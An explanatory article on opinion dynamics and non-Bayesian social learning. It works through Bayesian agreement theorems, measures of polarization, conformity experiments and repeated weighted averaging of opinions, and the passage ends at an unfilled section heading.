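# Non-Bayesian social learning: modelling how opinions change when people disagree about values or perspectives

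## Opinions, beliefs and the puzzle of lasting disagreement

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's positions on an issue change as they hear the positions of others. Psychologists and sociologists wrote the first formal models in the 1950s and 1960s, and statisticians, economists, physicists and control engineers have added to them since. Social learning, a related field based mainly in economics, is the study of how people work out a fact from their own evidence and from what others say or do. Models in both fields are Bayesian if the people in them revise probabilities exactly as the laws of probability require, and non-Bayesian if they follow any other rule.

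The two fields use the same words for different things. Here, a *state of the world* is a matter of fact, such as whether a drug works, that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and about which people can get evidence. A *belief* is a probability that a person assigns to a state of the world. An *opinion* is a position that a person holds on an issue, usually written as a number, and it need not have a true value. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017), a review of the modelling literature, uses the example of highway driving. The average speed of the cars on a highway is a fact, and a driver can have a belief about it. How fast people ought to drive is a matter of opinion. The driver's actual speed is behaviour, and it may match neither the belief nor the opinion. Like much of the literature, the review then uses "opinion" for all of these, which simplifies the mathematics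 but can mislead anyone choosing a model.

Beliefs and opinions are easy to confuse because both can be written as numbers. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways of coding an opinion: yes or no, the five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the 0-to-10 scale on which the European Social Survey places views about European unification, and, in theoretical work, any number between 0 and 1. A probability is also a number between 0 and 1. But probability theory fixes how far a given piece of evidence should move a belief of 0.7, and no comparable rule exists for an opinion of 0.7 on unification.

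A *network* is a set of people with links that show who listens to whom, sometimes weighted by how much. It is connected if a chain of links leads from anyone to anyone else. Once opinions stop changing, a population may have reached *consensus* (one shared opinion), *fragmentation* (several groups with different opinions) or *polarization* (two opposed groups with opinions far apart).

### Two people and a coin

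According to Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, a model of how people change their minds needs the views people start with, the information that reaches them, and a method for combining the two. In a Bayesian model, the starting view is a *prior* probability, the method is Bayes' rule, and the result is a *posterior* probability. The rule is simplest in odds form, where the posterior odds of one state over another equal the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under the first state than under the second.

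Suppose a coin is biased either towards heads, landing heads with probability 0.7, or towards tails, landing heads with probability 0.3. Ada and Ben both start with a probability of 0.5 that it is biased towards heads, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ada sees one flip, a head. A head is 7/3 times as likely if the coin is biased towards heads, so Ada's odds become 7 to 3 and Ada states a probability of 0.7. Ben sees two other flips, both tails. Each tail multiplies the odds by 3/7, so Ben's odds become 9 to 49 and Ben states a probability of 0.155.

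They tell each other only these numbers. Ada knows that Ben also started at even odds, so his odds of 9 to 49 must come entirely from what he saw, and they fit a surplus of two tails. She multiplies her own odds of 7/3 by 9/49, gets 3/7, and moves to 0.3. Ben reasons the same way from Ada's 0.7 and also arrives at 0.3, which is what a single person who had watched all three flips would believe.

Averaging the two stated numbers gives 0.43, which is wrong because it gives Ada's one flip as much weight as Ben's two. Changing the weights does not fix averaging in general. If Ada and Ben had each seen one head, on different flips, both would state 0.7, and every weighted average would be 0.7. But two heads justify odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of about 0.845, so Bayesians who already agree can still change each other's beliefs.

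### Why Bayesians cannot agree to disagree

The coin example illustrates a general result that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible states into cells, and the person knows only which cell contains the actual state. Something is common knowledge when it holds throughout a set of states that includes the actual one and consists of whole cells for Ada and whole cells for Ben. If it is common knowledge that Ada's posterior is *p* and Ben's is *q*, then Ada's posterior is *p* in every one of her cells in that set, so the probability of the event given the whole set is also *p*.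 The same reasoning for Ben gives *q*. Because they share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so *p* equals *q*.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a small example that goes back to Aumann's paper shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ada and Ben each judge the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. The card is the 1. Ada learns only whether it is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and says 1/2. Ben learns only whether it is the 4, finds that it is not, and says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's probability in advance. But Ben doesn't know that Ada knows his, because as far as he knows the card could be the 3, in which case Ada would think that he might have seen the 4 and be certain.

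Ada and Ben reach agreement by telling each other their probabilities. Ada says 1/2, but Ben learns nothing from this because she would say it whatever the card. Ben says 1/3, which publicly rules out the 4. If Ada had the pair 3–4, she would now know that the card was the 3 and would say 0. She says 1/2 again, so Ben concludes that the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if two people share a prior and each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they will reach a common posterior by repeatedly telling each other their posteriors and revising them. Agreement can take a long time. For any number of steps, the paper gives an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step and then agree.

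The agreed number is not always the one that pooling the evidence would give. A post on the online forum LessWrong that reviews the paper under the same title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the results match. Both say 1/6, as they would have whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, although showing each other the dice would settle the matter. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, because a stated probability generally reveals the evidence behind it. In the post's variant with slightly uneven dice, each face has its own probability, from 16.4% to 17.0%, so the number a person states reveals the roll. The result is less reassuring in practice, because people who round to whole percentages would lose most of that information.

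The theorems rest on demanding assumptions. The most important is the common prior, under which two people who had seen the same things would believe the same thing. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar see no good answer to where people would get a shared and reliable model of the world, and Bayesians who start from different priors, or who read the same evidence differently, can go on disagreeing. Each person must also report honestly, trust the other to be rational, and know how the other got their evidence. In another of the LessWrong examples, a coin is biased 90% towards either heads or tails, and two people who have each seen it land heads both say there is a 90% chance that it favours heads. If they know they saw different flips, both should move to about 99%. If they know they saw the same flip, both should stay at 90%. If there is an even chance that the flips were the same, the right answer is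 about 94%. In a large network, Ben's estimate may already reflect what Ada told a third person last week, and it soon becomes impractical to work out which evidence has already been counted.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, unless one speaker claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. For example, one speaker could say 3/4 every time while the other says 1/4, 1/4 and then 3/4, and some set of private evidence would make this consistent with Bayes' rule. Without knowing what evidence the speakers had, one therefore cannot tell from a transcript of such an exchange that they are not updating by Bayes' rule.

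### Two uses of "non-Bayesian"

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar call every model that does not use Bayes' rule non-Bayesian, including models in which people catch opinions much as they catch diseases. The label therefore covers two quite different kinds of work.

In the first kind of non-Bayesian social learning, people are trying to learn the truth but use a rule of thumb because Bayes' rule is too hard. Economists usually mean this kind, and *A model of opinion dynamics evolving via a preferential attachment mechanism* (2026) also distinguishes optimal updating from simpler heuristics. Mossel and Tamuz (2014) formalise it in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*. The state of the world is 0 or 1, and each person gets a private signal that is right more often than not. Everyone then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they listen to. A person has learned if their final number, rounded to 0 or 1,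 matches the true state.

Rules of thumb can do well by this standard when evidence keeps arriving. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) proves that everyone almost surely learns the true state, even if people combine each other's beliefs in different ways and those ways change over time. One condition is that nobody starts by giving any state a probability of zero. People learn no faster than an imaginary person who always had the most informative signal available at that moment.

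In the second enterprise there is no fact to learn, so people's opinions cannot be mistaken. *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks* (2013) models people who move towards the views of friends and away from those of enemies. It describes them as simply following this rule, with no interest in any model of the world. Their opinions may converge, split into clusters or swing back and forth.

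Researchers often use the same equation for beliefs about facts and for opinions without a true value, which confuses readers. Averaging 0.7 and 0.155 is an error if the numbers are beliefs about a coin, but two neighbours who think the speed limit should be 100 and 130 kilometres an hour make no error by settling on 115. A rule for learning a truth can be judged by its accuracy compared with the Bayesian answer, but a rule for opinions without a true value can be judged only by whether people behave that way.

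### Abelson's puzzle

Bayesians with a common prior end in agreement, and so do people who follow the simplest rule of social influence. Early modellers assumed, based on conformity experiments, that when two people interact, each moves towards the other by a constant fraction of the distance between them. If two people start at 0 and 10 and each moves a fifth of the way in every round, the gap shrinks to 6, then 3.6, and after ten rounds it is 0.06. Weaker influence delays agreement but does not prevent it. If each moves only a hundredth of the way, the gap still falls below 0.001 after 500 rounds.

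The same happens in a large group. Nobody who averages can end up above the highest opinion they take in, so the group's highest opinion can never rise, and anyone who holds it and listens to someone with a lower opinion moves down. Likewise, the lowest opinion can never fall. In a connected network this pull eventually reaches everyone, and the highest and lowest opinions converge. There are exceptions, such as two people who swap opinions completely in every round and so never agree, but even they converge if one of them keeps some weight on their own view.

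In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson showed that a very broad class of models leads to agreement. Studies of real communities, however, kept finding opinion clustered in two opposing camps, and Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get that result. Flache and colleagues trace the question forward to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who asked in 1997 why all differences do not eventually disappear if people grow more alike when they interact.

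Flache and colleagues point out that groups do agree on many things, which observers overlook because nobody argues about them any more. It is therefore not absurd for a model to predict consensus, but these models always predict it unless parts of the network are completely cut off from one another. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, explains that sociologists consider this a serious limitation because they see lasting disagreement as a normal feature of societies, so a theory of agreement must also identify the conditions under which agreement fails.

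Abelson responded with a simulation in which the pattern of influence changes as opinions diverge. Friedkin argues that this complexity is unnecessary, because a fixed network can sustain disagreement if people keep some attachment to their initial opinions. Other models let people ignore views far from their own, or be repelled by them. Each of these assumptions can prevent consensus, so a divided population is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

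### Measuring division

The meaning of "divided" determines what the models should explain. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, observe that polarization is both a state and a process, because opinions in a population can be far apart or moving further apart. They distinguish four principles of polarization, which amount to spread, bimodality, alignment across issues and distance between groups.

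Spread is how far apart opinions lie. The crudest measure is the range from the lowest opinion to the highest. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), who distinguish nine senses of polarization in *Understanding Polarization*, note that the range ignores everyone in between. Starnini and colleagues use the standard deviation, scaled so that consensus scores 0 and an even split between the two extremes scores 1. Bimodality is the degree to which people gather in two camps with few in the middle. DiMaggio and colleagues measure it by kurtosis, scaled so that a bell curve scores 0 and two equal camps score −2. Starnini and colleagues measure fragmentation by the effective number of opinions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of people holding each opinion. They borrow this formula from political scientists, who use it to count parties.

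These measures can disagree. Here they are for five invented populations on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Population | Spread | Kurtosis | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 1.00 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half at 4, half at 6 | 0.20 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Equal shares at all eleven points | 0.63 | −1.2 | 11.0 |
| 85% at 0, 15% at 10 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10% at 0, 80% at 5, 10% at 10 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

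The first two rows have the same kurtosis, though one describes implacable opponents and the other people who nearly agree. The last two rows adapt a pair of cases that Starnini and colleagues use to argue that "most consensual" has no unique meaning. The population with most people in the middle is less divided when measured by spread, but the one with the 85% majority is less divided when measured by the effective number of opinions. Kurtosis is nearly the same for both, and it does not show that everyone in the fourth row is at one extreme or the other.

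A measure of polarization by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray combines the distance between people's opinions with the size of the camps. It adds up the distances between all pairs of people, and a parameter can give extra weight to pairs that involve a large camp. When the parameter is zero, the measure is the average distance between two people picked at random. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any single measure will be generally accepted.

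Spread and bimodality describe opinion on one issue at a time, so they miss alignment, the extent to which a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everybody takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by tossing a coin. Each issue would be as polarized as possible, yet allies on one would often be opponents on the next, and lasting political camps could not form. DiMaggio and colleagues measure alignment with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic between 0 and 1 for how strongly a set of survey answers go together. Distance between groups is the difference in opinion between, for instance, supporters of two parties. Starnini and colleagues point out that this distance can be large even when opinions in the population as a whole have a single peak in the middle.

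DiMaggio and colleagues applied all four measures to twenty years of American survey data on social issues and found little sign that the country was splitting in two, although commentators at the time were sure that it was. The exceptions were attitudes to abortion and a difference in opinion between people who identified as Republicans and those who identified as Democrats.

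## Deciding whether people disagree about information, perspectives or values

Measures of division such as spread and bimodality show how far apart people are but not why, and the reason determines what could bring them together. Two forecasters who put the chance of a recession at 0.3 and 0.8 may have read different reports, and swapping them could resolve the disagreement. Two voters who rate a new tax at 3 and 8 out of 10 may already agree on all its effects, in which case no report will bring them closer. A modeller who treats both gaps as the same kind of distance will pick the wrong updating rule for one of them.

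The first step is to check whether people are answering the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people disagree about a proposition if, for example, one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgment. They also disagree, in a slightly artificial sense, if they have different levels of confidence in it. In each case, both people must be considering the same proposition. Someone who wants a tax of 60 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide and someone who wants 220 dollars per ton of carbon want the same tax, because a ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide.

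### Three questions to ask in order

A researcher can first ask whether the disagreement would end if everyone saw all the evidence. If so, people disagree about information, as Ada and Ben did about the coin until each worked out what the other had seen. The researcher can often test this directly by giving everyone the same material and asking for their opinions again.

People differ in perspective if the remaining gap would close once they also had the same priors and read the evidence the same way. For example, Carla thinks, before any flips, that the coin favours heads with probability 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. She then sees all three flips, one head and two tails, which together multiply anyone's odds by 3/7. Her odds become 27 to 7, or a probability of 0.79. Ada, who started at 0.5, ends at 0.3 after the same three flips, and both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

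To find out whether people disagree because of their priors, one can ask each person how many times as likely the flips would be if the coin favoured heads than if it favoured tails. If both answer 3/7, they interpret the flips in the same way, and dividing Carla's final odds by 3/7 recovers her prior odds of 9 to 1. If Carla can also explain her prior of 0.9, say because she knows that the shop mostly sells coins biased towards heads, then her reason is evidence that she could share, and the disagreement is again about information. A difference in perspective is the part of the disagreement that people can't resolve by sharing evidence.

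Different priors matter less as evidence accumulates. Once tails outnumber heads by ten, both Carla and Ada would put the probability of a heads bias below 0.002. Disagreements about how to interpret the evidence may not shrink. Dev thinks the person calling out the flips is swapping heads and tails. Each reported tail makes Dev surer that the coin favours heads, so more reports of tails move Dev's and Ada's beliefs further apart.

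Any disagreement left after both questions is about values. Eva and Finn live in a small country and agree that a ton of emissions does 60 dollars of harm, practically all of it abroad. Eva counts harm to foreigners fully and wants a tax of 60 dollars a ton. Finn counts it at half and wants a tax of 30 dollars. They would still want different taxes if they had the same evidence and the same priors, because no study measures how much a foreigner's loss should matter to Finn.

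People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about both facts and values. If Eva thought the harm was only 30 dollars, she would want a tax of 30, the same as Finn. If a new study then convinced her that the harm was 60, she would want a tax of 60 while Finn still wanted 30, so better information would have produced an open disagreement. A model that tracks only the preferred tax would have recorded consensus before the study and could not have predicted the split.

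Because the question about values comes last, any disagreement that remains after the other two is treated as a difference in values. Someone who keeps their evidence private, or doesn't trust the material they are shown, will then seem to have different values. It is safer to look for direct signs of a value difference, for instance by asking Finn how much weight harm abroad should get, than to infer one from a disagreement that persists.

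### What an opinion number stands for

The same number can represent an estimate of a quantity, a probability, a preferred policy or a strength of approval. Models of opinion dynamics usually average all four in the same way, though averaging makes sense under different conditions for each.

| The number is | Example | Averaging makes sense if | A weight on someone else should reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
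| An estimate | Harm of 60 dollars a ton | People's errors are independent | That person's accuracy |
| A probability | 0.3 that the coin favours heads | People saw the same evidence and differ only through slips in judging it | That person's skill in judging the evidence |
| A preferred policy | A tax of 30 dollars a ton | Options in between exist and people are willing to compromise | Respect, bargaining power or pressure |
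| A strength of approval | 7 out of 10 for the tax | Steps on the scale mean the same to everyone | Respect, closeness or pressure |

Averaging works best for estimates. If two people each typically miss the true harm by 10 dollars, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates typically misses by about 7 dollars. If one person's typical error is twice the other's, the best weights are 4/5 for the more accurate person and 1/5 for the other. If both copied their figure from the same report, averaging doesn't help. As the coin example showed, averaging probabilities ignores the fact that people hold separate pieces of evidence.

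Averaging people's preferred policies makes sense only when a compromise is possible. If one village wants a new road to run north of a lake and another wants it to run south, they can't settle on a route through the middle. Approval ratings can be ambiguous. A 5 out of 10 may mean indifference, mixed feelings or no view at all, and Starnini and colleagues warn that even when the options are yes, neutral and no, being neutral may differ from abstaining.

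Psychologists draw a similar line between attitudes and beliefs. Wyer and Albarracín (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, also treat beliefs as probabilities. In *Attitudes*, Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues adopt the definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. They add that most political, aesthetic and consumer preferences vary from person to person. But people agree closely about which faces are attractive, which is also an evaluation, so agreement alone is not a reliable sign of a fact.

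A person's attitude usually depends partly on their beliefs. In psychologists' expectancy-value models, an attitude to something is a sum over its attributes, where each term is the probability that the thing has the attribute multiplied by how good or bad the person finds that attribute. Suppose Eva is 80% sure that a tax will cut emissions, which she values at +3, and 50% sure that it will hurt poor households, which she values at −2. Her attitude is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Finn differs from Eva only in valuing harm to poor households at −4, so his attitude is 0.4. Gita differs from Eva only in being certain that the tax will hurt poor households, so her attitude is also 0.4. Evidence that convinced Finn and Gita that the tax spares the poor would raise both their attitudes by 2 points, but evidence that convinced them that it hurts the poor would lower Finn's by 2 and leave Gita's unchanged.

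How much people think they disagree can depend on more than the distance between their ratings. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo asked 238 American adults to rate statements about science, religion, politics or morality from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (100). The participants then saw the supposed ratings of twelve other people and judged how much they disagreed with each. The gap between the two ratings predicted these judgments, but predictions improved when the researchers also took into account how extreme the participant's own rating was. In the paper's example, three people put the probability of climate change at 0.52, 0.76 and 1. The gaps are equal, but the first person seems to disagree with the second more than the second does with the third. Extremity also helped to predict whether participants thought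 the other person biased, cold or incompetent. Models in which people react only to distance omit the effect of extremity.

### What an influence weight means

In an averaging model, a weight of 0.3 on Ben's opinion means that Ada moves 30% of the way towards it. The equation doesn't include her reason for moving. She may think Ben knows more than she does, respect him, want to be like him, or want to avoid a quarrel.

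The standard distinction between informational and normative influence comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect of them, and may say things that they don't believe. Deutsch and Gerard give the example of someone who judges one line to be longer than another, then gets the opposite answer from an instrument that they consider infallible. They may well change their mind, but almost certainly not to please the instrument. A useful question about the weight a person gives to someone else's opinion is therefore how much of it would remain if the same number came from a trusted instrument.

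*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) summarises a finer scheme by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. People comply with a group that can reward or punish them. They identify with a group that attracts them and that they want to stay close to. They internalise the view of a source that they find credible and that fits their own values. For a modeller, these differences matter most when conditions change. A weight based on compliance should shrink once the group can no longer reward or punish the person. A weight based on identification should last as long as the relationship. A weight based on credibility should vary with the topic. If Ben knows a lot about coins and nothing about tax, a single influence matrix can't serve for both.

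Whose opinion carries weight also seems to depend on the question. In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Eric Nelson, people's confidence in a belief rose more when a dissimilar person agreed with them, and their confidence in a value judgment rose more when a similar person did. A plausible reason is that someone with a different background is less likely to share your blind spots about a fact, while only someone with similar tastes is much of a guide to what you will find worthwhile.

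*Three kinds of opinion comparison* (Suls, Martin and Wheeler, 2000) refined the idea and supported it with four new studies. People who wonder "Do I like X?" compare themselves mostly with others who are similar in relevant ways. People who wonder "Is X correct?" look to experts, but prefer those who share certain basic values with them. People who wonder "Will I like X?" turn to someone who has already tried it and whose past tastes are a consistent guide to their own. A friend's enthusiasm for a film is therefore information about whether you will like it, so influence over tastes is not always social pressure.

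### Pressure and information in the laboratory

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences with a task that the psychologist Solomon Asch had devised a few years earlier. A participant matches a line with one of three others, which is easy, after hearing several confederates, who secretly work for the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students, each of whom faced unanimous wrong answers from three others 24 times. Students who sat with the confederates and answered aloud gave the same wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the false answers as lights on a panel did so 5.92 times on average.

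In a further version, also behind partitions, Deutsch and Gerard told the students that they formed a group and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to an average of 12.47 out of a possible 24, although the prize was for accuracy. Seven of these fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none did in the version without a group. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that belonging to a group, even a trivial one, greatly strengthens normative influence. The prize could also have given students an informational reason to follow the others, by leading them to assume that the others were trying harder to be right. Deutsch and Gerard assumed that students trusted the others equally in both versions.

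Students who first wrote down and signed their own answer, knowing that the experimenter would collect the sheet, averaged only 2.52 errors face to face and 1.38 behind partitions. Writing the answer on a pad and then wiping it clean reduced errors less, to 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard treat this as normative influence working in the other direction, since people also feel obliged to stand by their own stated judgment.

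The students behind partitions are the hardest case to interpret. They made nearly six errors each, while Asch's control participants, who judged alone, made far less than one, so other people's answers had a large effect. Deutsch and Gerard take this effect as evidence of informational influence, but questionnaires showed that many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some pressure remained.

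Anonymous answers are a weak test of people's motives for agreeing. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, reports that a synthesis of 97 Asch-type studies found no more agreement in public than in private. Wood also describes experiments in which people adjusted their views to get on with a discussion partner and kept the adjusted views when they later answered privately. Pressure can even change people's beliefs about their own actions. When experimenters falsely accused people of carelessness while typing fast at a computer, many confessed, more than half later talked about it as something they had done, and over a third invented details to support it.

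Paying people for correct answers is a more informative test, because giving a wrong answer just to fit in then costs them money. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern, placing each among five confederates. The error rate was 33%, close to Asch's figure, and fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. In an earlier experiment that they describe, 90 people identified suspects after hearing two confederates give wrong answers. Rewards roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

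We would expect that reversal if both influences were at work. On an easy task, people learn nothing useful from others' wrong answers, so a reward for accuracy is a reason to ignore them. Those answers look like evidence when the task is hard, and the same reward is then a reason to use them. An online experiment with 391 people answering trivia questions fits this account, since payment made them more likely to choose the most popular answer. However, Franzen and Mader call the earlier findings inconclusive and note that several of the samples were small.

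### Do people treat questions of fact and value differently?

Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, had groups discuss either an "intellective" issue, where they tried to find the correct answer, or a "judgmental" one, where they had to decide on the moral or appropriate position. Some groups had to be unanimous and others could decide by majority. Kaplan and Miller analysed what members said and found that they mainly exchanged facts and arguments on the intellective issue, but relied more on what others preferred and what the group expected on the judgmental one. This difference was larger when groups had to be unanimous.

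Preferences shifted most when a group had to reach unanimity on a value issue, and members were least satisfied when a majority decided one. Perhaps a majority can outvote people who hold out on a moral question, whereas a unanimous group has to persuade them or wear them down. A model of a jury or committee therefore needs to include the decision rule as well as the weights. It should also allow members to concede without changing their minds, which matters for predicting what they will think a month later.

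Later experiments support a difference between kinds of question, but the difference isn't simply that people change their minds about facts because of arguments and about values because of social pressure. Wood concludes that a majority influences personal preferences especially strongly and judgments of objective things less, presumably because a majority's taste is a clue to what one will like oneself. In an experiment included in Capuano and Chekroun's review, five thousand people who rated music online likewise responded more to social feedback than to informational feedback.

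People treat moral questions differently from tastes. In experiments that Capuano and Chekroun cover, adults conformed more on social norms and matters of decency than on moral norms, and their moral judgments were also more stable over time. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that 132 four-year-olds went along with other children more readily on conventions, such as wearing a swimsuit to day care, than on whether it is acceptable to hit someone. They resisted the other children equally on moral questions and on a visual task with a right answer, so in this respect they treated "hitting is wrong" more like a fact than a custom. In a 2020 study, 250 children aged four and five likewise gave more weight to the majority in a language task, where usage is a convention, than in a task about cause and effect.

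Many people still conform on moral questions. In a study of 170 students, 80% expressed less opposition to torture in an online chat than they had beforehand, although those with stronger moral convictions conformed less, both publicly and privately. In a 2020 experiment, 83% of 179 students went along at least once with a group that chose too harsh or too lenient a punishment for sexual harassment. Participants in *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* (2023) conformed whether the choice was moral (about lives) or economic (about money).

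Franzen and Mader found that people conformed 38% of the time on political statements, such as that trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, and 33% of the time when judging the lengths of lines. The two rates are not quite the same measure, because the 33% counts wrong answers and political questions have no correct answer. In an older experiment, 19% of people answering alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw others agree.

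Mallinson and Hatemi compared the effects of reading and discussion on people's opinions about a local political issue in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*. Among participants who read material that contradicted their opinion, 8% changed their minds, compared with 38% of those who discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. The difference may not be due to social pressure alone, because a discussion also supplies arguments. The study was also small, with only 58 participants. A 2021 experiment with 241 mock jurors also suggests that discussion does more than apply pressure, since the changes in their votes after deliberation came partly from changes in how they rated the evidence.

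More recent moral experiments have the same weakness. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (2024), people judged whether someone was mainly good or mainly bad after learning what human or nonhuman agents thought. The dilemmas were ambiguous, so participants may have treated these judgments as information instead of yielding to pressure, and the design cannot separate these explanations. One team used a more direct method with children aged three and a half, tracking their gaze as they watched adults misjudge which of two animals had more dots. If a child gave the adults' wrong answer but looked at the correct animal, the researchers inferred that the child had yielded to pressure. If the child looked at the wrong animal too, they inferred that the child had believed the adults.

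These experiments are evidence against using one susceptibility for a whole population on every issue. People seem to change their opinions more readily on tastes, conventions and hard factual questions than on plain facts and strong moral convictions. The figures are harder to use in a model, because nearly all come from experiments with a single short session, and many from students.

### Disputes that mix all three

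Hardly any real dispute is only about information, perspectives or values, so the three questions rarely sort disputes cleanly. People who disagree about a carbon tax usually disagree about the harm from emissions, whom to trust about that harm, and what they owe to foreigners. The parts also influence one another. Barron, Becker and Huck found in *Motivated Political Reasoning* that moral values affect factual beliefs. Values also shape what evidence people see. In an experiment that Wood describes, people who wanted to be accurate chose to read arguments on both sides, while people who wanted to defend their position chose arguments that supported it. If people place more trust in experts who share their values, as Suls and colleagues argue, two people with different values will read the same expert report differently.

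The objection counts against sorting whole disputes into three categories, but a modeller can still split a single opinion into its parts. Suppose Eva thinks a ton of emissions does 60 dollars of harm abroad and counts it fully, so she wants a tax of 60 dollars. Finn now thinks the harm is 40 dollars and counts it by half, so he wants a tax of 20 dollars. The gap is 40 dollars. If they agreed that the harm was 60 dollars, Finn would want 30 and the gap would be 30. If they agreed that it was 40 dollars, Eva would want 40 and the gap would be 20. Values therefore account for between half and three quarters of the disagreement, and no single percentage is right, because the effect of the value difference depends on how large the harm is.

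The forecast also depends on what people average. If Eva and Finn average their preferred taxes, they settle on 40. If they average the harm and the weight on foreigners separately, they get 50 dollars and 0.75, and a tax of 37.50. If they average only their estimates of the harm, Eva wants 50 and Finn 25, and they keep disagreeing for as long as their values stay fixed. Disagreement can therefore last without stubbornness about facts or a break in the network, which is another possible answer to Abelson's puzzle.

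A survey can ask respondents separately for their estimate of the harm, the weight they put on people abroad and the tax they prefer. If the first two don't roughly predict the third, people are using some consideration that the model leaves out. Someone who dislikes taxes may still report a low estimate of the harm for that reason. Researchers can check for this by paying respondents for accurate answers where the true figure is known. They can also ask about the harm alongside different remedies, such as a tax for half the sample and a clean energy subsidy for the other half. The harm of a ton of emissions doesn't depend on the remedy, so if the two groups' estimates differ, they partly reflect preferences about the policy.

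When information, perspectives and values can't be measured separately, a modeller can still give the same evidence to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. If two camps are 4 points apart on a ten-point scale without the evidence and 3 points apart with it, information accounts for about 1 point. The other 3 could be due to perspective, values or distrust of the material. To help separate these, the modeller can ask people how likely they would have been to see that evidence if the other side were right. Someone who finds it as surprising as their opponents do, but still wants a different policy, probably differs from them in priors or values rather than in how they read the evidence.

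## Repeated averaging: setting the weights and computing the outcome

The simplest way to model how numerical opinions change is repeated averaging. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the current opinions of the people they listen to, usually including themselves. The psychologist John French proposed a version of this rule in 1956, the mathematician Frank Harary proved in 1959 under what conditions it leads to unanimity, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974 in *Reaching a Consensus*.

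Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that French and DeGroot used the rule for different purposes. French wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to move the group's opinion, and assumed that people give equal weight to every opinion they see. DeGroot wanted a way for experts with different probabilities to agree on one set of probabilities. An earlier method treated the experts as gamblers betting on horses and found the equilibrium of their bets by solving an optimization problem. In DeGroot's procedure, each expert only averages the opinions of people they trust, and nobody needs to know what the whole group thinks.

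The weights go into an *influence matrix*, a table with one row per person. Each row lists the weights that person gives to everyone's current opinions, and these add up to 1. Suppose three people, A, B and C, put the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at 0, 20 and 100 dollars. A and C hear B but not each other.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
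| B's row | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C's row | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first round, B moves to 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 35, A moves to 10 and C moves to 60. They then average again, starting from these new opinions.

| Round | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 35 | 47.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 28.75 | 35 | 41.25 | 12.5 |
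| 4 | 31.9 | 35 | 38.1 | 6.25 |

All three are heading for 35, although the plain mean of the starting opinions is 40.

### Long-run influence

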